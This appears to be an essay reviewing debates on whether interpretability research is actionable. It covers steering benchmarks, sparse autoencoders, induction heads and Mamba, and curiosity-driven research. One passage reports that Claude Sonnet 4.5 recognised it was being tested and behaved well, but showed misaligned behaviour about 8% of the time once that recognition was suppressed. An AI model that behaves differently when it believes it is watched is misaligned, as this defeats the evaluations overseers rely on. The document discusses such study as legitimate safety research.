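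The strongest evidence comes from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which directly compared ways to steer a language model, meaning to make it include a chosen concept in its answers. For example, a model steered toward the Golden Gate Bridge and asked for a recipe should suggest one that mentions the bridge. The comparison used 500 concepts for each of two layers in the two-billion-parameter and nine-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2.

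Another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which penalises a low score more than an ordinary average does. Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give

3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5

and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well each method detects whether a passage contains a concept. The detection score is the chance that a passage with the concept ranks above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

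| Method | How it works | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Gives a language model instructions in words | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | Trains a small change to the model's internal activity | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA | Trains a small addition to the model's weights | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | Learns one direction in the activity for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
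| Difference in means | Subtracts average activity without the concept from average activity with it | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Uses a feature found without labelled examples | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | Learns the direction that best predicts the concept | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting steered the models best, and its advantage was greater on the larger model. Its score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the score of ReFT-r1, the team's own new method, fell slightly.

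The results are not a clear defeat for interpretability. Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as ordinary fine-tuning, but Orgad and colleagues list the technique behind it, representation fine-tuning, as a success inspired by interpretability findings. LoReFT steered models better than LoRA, a standard method for efficient fine-tuning. Interpretability methods also had the highest detection scores, although the detection test was fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

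Methods that detected a concept well often steered badly. The linear probe was among the best at detection and among the worst at steering. Using labelled examples to choose better sparse-autoencoder features raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered steering, from 0.165 to 0.157. Finding where a model represents a concept therefore doesn't necessarily give an engineer a way to control it.

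Wu and colleagues thought that poor automatic labels partly explained the weak results for sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this in *Steering LLMs?* by matching features to the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. A feature that was often active in posts tagged "baseball" might get that label. With the new labels, sparse autoencoders steered about as well as LoRA had in the original study, but not as well as prompting.

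This comparison favors sparse autoencoders because the LoRA scores came from the original concepts, and the new labels were simpler. Prompting also improved with the new labels, so LoRA might have too. But when Jørgensen and Hansen looked only at how well the answers included the concept, most of the gap between sparse autoencoders and prompting had closed. Some of these features evidently do affect what their labels describe.

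The two studies answer different questions. An engineer choosing a steering method today should usually start with prompting. A researcher who wants to know whether a feature represents baseball learns something by changing that feature, even if a prompt would produce a better answer about baseball. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering by features as "controlled damage" to the model and think it is more useful in research than in products.

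### Induction heads and the Mamba architecture

Orgad and colleagues also say interpretability can improve the design of future models. Their example is the induction head, a part of a transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. If a text has already mentioned "Harry Potter", an induction head can help the model predict "Potter" when "Harry" appears again. They say the discovery of induction heads directly influenced the design of Mamba, a type of language model that does not use attention.

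Mamba is a state-space model. It processes text in order and keeps a fixed-size memory, while attention can look back at every earlier token. Older state-space models updated their memory the same way for every token. Mamba's updates are selective, meaning the current token affects what the model stores and discards.

In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) trained a two-layer model on an induction task, a test of recall, using sequences of 256 tokens, then tested it on sequences of up to 1,048,576 tokens. They report that the selective layer can solve the task perfectly because it stores the relevant token and ignores everything in between. This shows that the layer can do what an induction head does, but it doesn't show how the designers arrived at the layer.

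An earlier state-space model provides better evidence of influence. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) investigated why such models were worse than attention at language by testing them on an induction task and on associative recall, an older task in which the model has to remember several pairs of items.

| Task | Guessing | Two older state-space models | New layer | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
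| Induction | 5.0 | 35.6 and 6.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Associative recall | 25.0 | 86.0 and 78.0 | 99.8 | 100.0 |

The researchers say that what they learned from these tasks improved performance on real language. The induction task also exposed the older models' weakness much more clearly than associative recall did.

Interpretability research gave the designers of state-space models a useful test, and they then worked out what kind of layer would pass it. This did influence design, but less directly than the phrase "directly influencing" Mamba's selective updates suggests. The definition that Orgad and colleagues use also requires that the finding led to a decision nobody would otherwise have made. That is hard to establish here, because associative recall alone would have shown that the older models were worse than attention.

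The example is also awkward for Barbiero and colleagues. In their comparison of methods, they mark induction heads as satisfying none of their three symmetries, yet discovering these heads helped engineers build better models.

### Working on specific safety problems

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would instead work on specific problems in making artificial general intelligence safe. They recommend giving each project a proxy task, which is an experiment on a current model that shows whether researchers are making progress on the larger problem. They also recommend trying the simplest methods first and developing new ones only if those fail.

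Their main example is a safety test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests, but it had also become much better at recognising that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity associated with this recognition and subtracted it. The model then showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. The researchers found the pattern by comparing just two prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

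This is a good example of an actionable finding because it changed what Anthropic could conclude from its tests. Fine-tuning was not an easy alternative, since it is hard to write training examples realistic enough to pass for ordinary use. The Google DeepMind team acknowledges that changing a model's activity in such experiments can have side effects. Researchers have to check that the new behaviour isn't one of them.

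A Google DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging them by how accurately they could reconstruct a model's activity from a few features. The researchers now think they learned little from this measure, because nobody knew how small the error had to be for the features to be useful. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had expected classifiers built on these features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. However, sparse autoencoders helped them discover unexpected things about models.

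The same criticism applies to other measures of interpretability. Barbiero's group measured how far Steerling-8B violates the dependence condition, but nobody has shown what score a user needs. Similarly, nobody has shown how small a circuit must be before an engineer can use it to correct a model.

The Google DeepMind team also saw no sign that models built to be interpretable would become cheap enough for frontier use. Steerling-8B has since made that outcome look less unlikely, though it is far smaller than a frontier model.

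Orgad and colleagues accept better performance as a goal alongside safety. Some safety researchers object that interpretability findings which make models more capable could also make them more dangerous. They might agree that induction heads influenced Mamba but not consider this a success.

### Research driven by curiosity

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) replied to Nanda's team with a story about Venetian glass. By 1600, glassmakers in Venice were grinding lenses for spectacles, which had an obvious use. In 1609, Galileo used local glass to build a telescope that magnified about twenty times. He showed Venice's senators ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye, and they doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, where it had no practical use, and discovered the moons of Jupiter.

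Bau thinks neural networks offer a similar opportunity. People have long asked what thinking is, with humans as their main example. Researchers now have a second example, and they can inspect every calculation in it. He would pursue these questions even without a practical reason.

The story is selective, because people remember Galileo and forget the curious people who found nothing. One reader objected that Galileo was already deeply interested in the major astronomical questions of his time. Bau agreed that some questions are more important than others, and added a passage about Copernicus's theory that the Earth orbits the Sun. Galileo had also shown that his telescope worked for viewing ships before he relied on it to study planets.

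This brings Bau closer to the Google DeepMind team, which also allows exploratory projects. The team recommends limiting them to a set period, ideally about two weeks, then looking for a task that tests what the researchers have learned, and moving on if they can't find one. Bau would let them continue, which is easier to defend for a university than for a company team that wants results within ten years.

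Orgad and colleagues say they don't disagree with Bau, because they don't expect all research to be useful immediately. But they want actionability to be a core criterion for evaluating research. A reviewer who applied that criterion strictly might have rejected the 2021 study of language-model memory that later led to editing methods.

Bau thinks the most important purpose of interpretability is to help people keep understanding the world as AI becomes more capable. This raises a more basic difficulty for anyone who treats interpretability only as a means. Someone who learns how a model works but makes no new decision has gained nothing actionable in Orgad's sense, but that understanding may be exactly what they wanted. This is compatible with Krishnan's argument, which is only that interpretability is a means in many cases.

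### The two senses of "actionable"

Barbiero and colleagues sympathise with the demand for practical results, but object that neither Orgad's group nor Nanda's explains how to meet it when designing a model. They are right, since an engineer could follow every item on Orgad's checklist without learning whether to use a linear predictor or a decision tree. But the checklist is for evaluating research on any kind of model, so it was unlikely to specify an architecture.

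The Standard Interpretable Model is very concrete by Orgad and colleagues' criteria, since its procedure ends with a network that an engineer can train. Its validation is weaker. Barbiero and colleagues compared steering only among models with concepts, while Orgad and colleagues would also want a comparison with fine-tuning or prompting. Barbiero and colleagues also didn't test whether people made better decisions with the models, and the apartment-price experiments are a reason not to assume that they would.

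Barbiero and colleagues are right that proving a formal property doesn't require a user study, but a hospital also needs to know whether the property is worth paying for.

Orgad and colleagues cite concept bottleneck models as a way for experts to control a model's output, and Barbiero and colleagues say these models satisfy two symmetries by design. But Koh's team only simulated expert corrections to its knee X-ray model. A trial could give some radiologists that model and others an ordinary network of similar accuracy, then compare how well the two groups grade X-rays. If the first group did better, the designers would have evidence that their definition is actionable in both senses.
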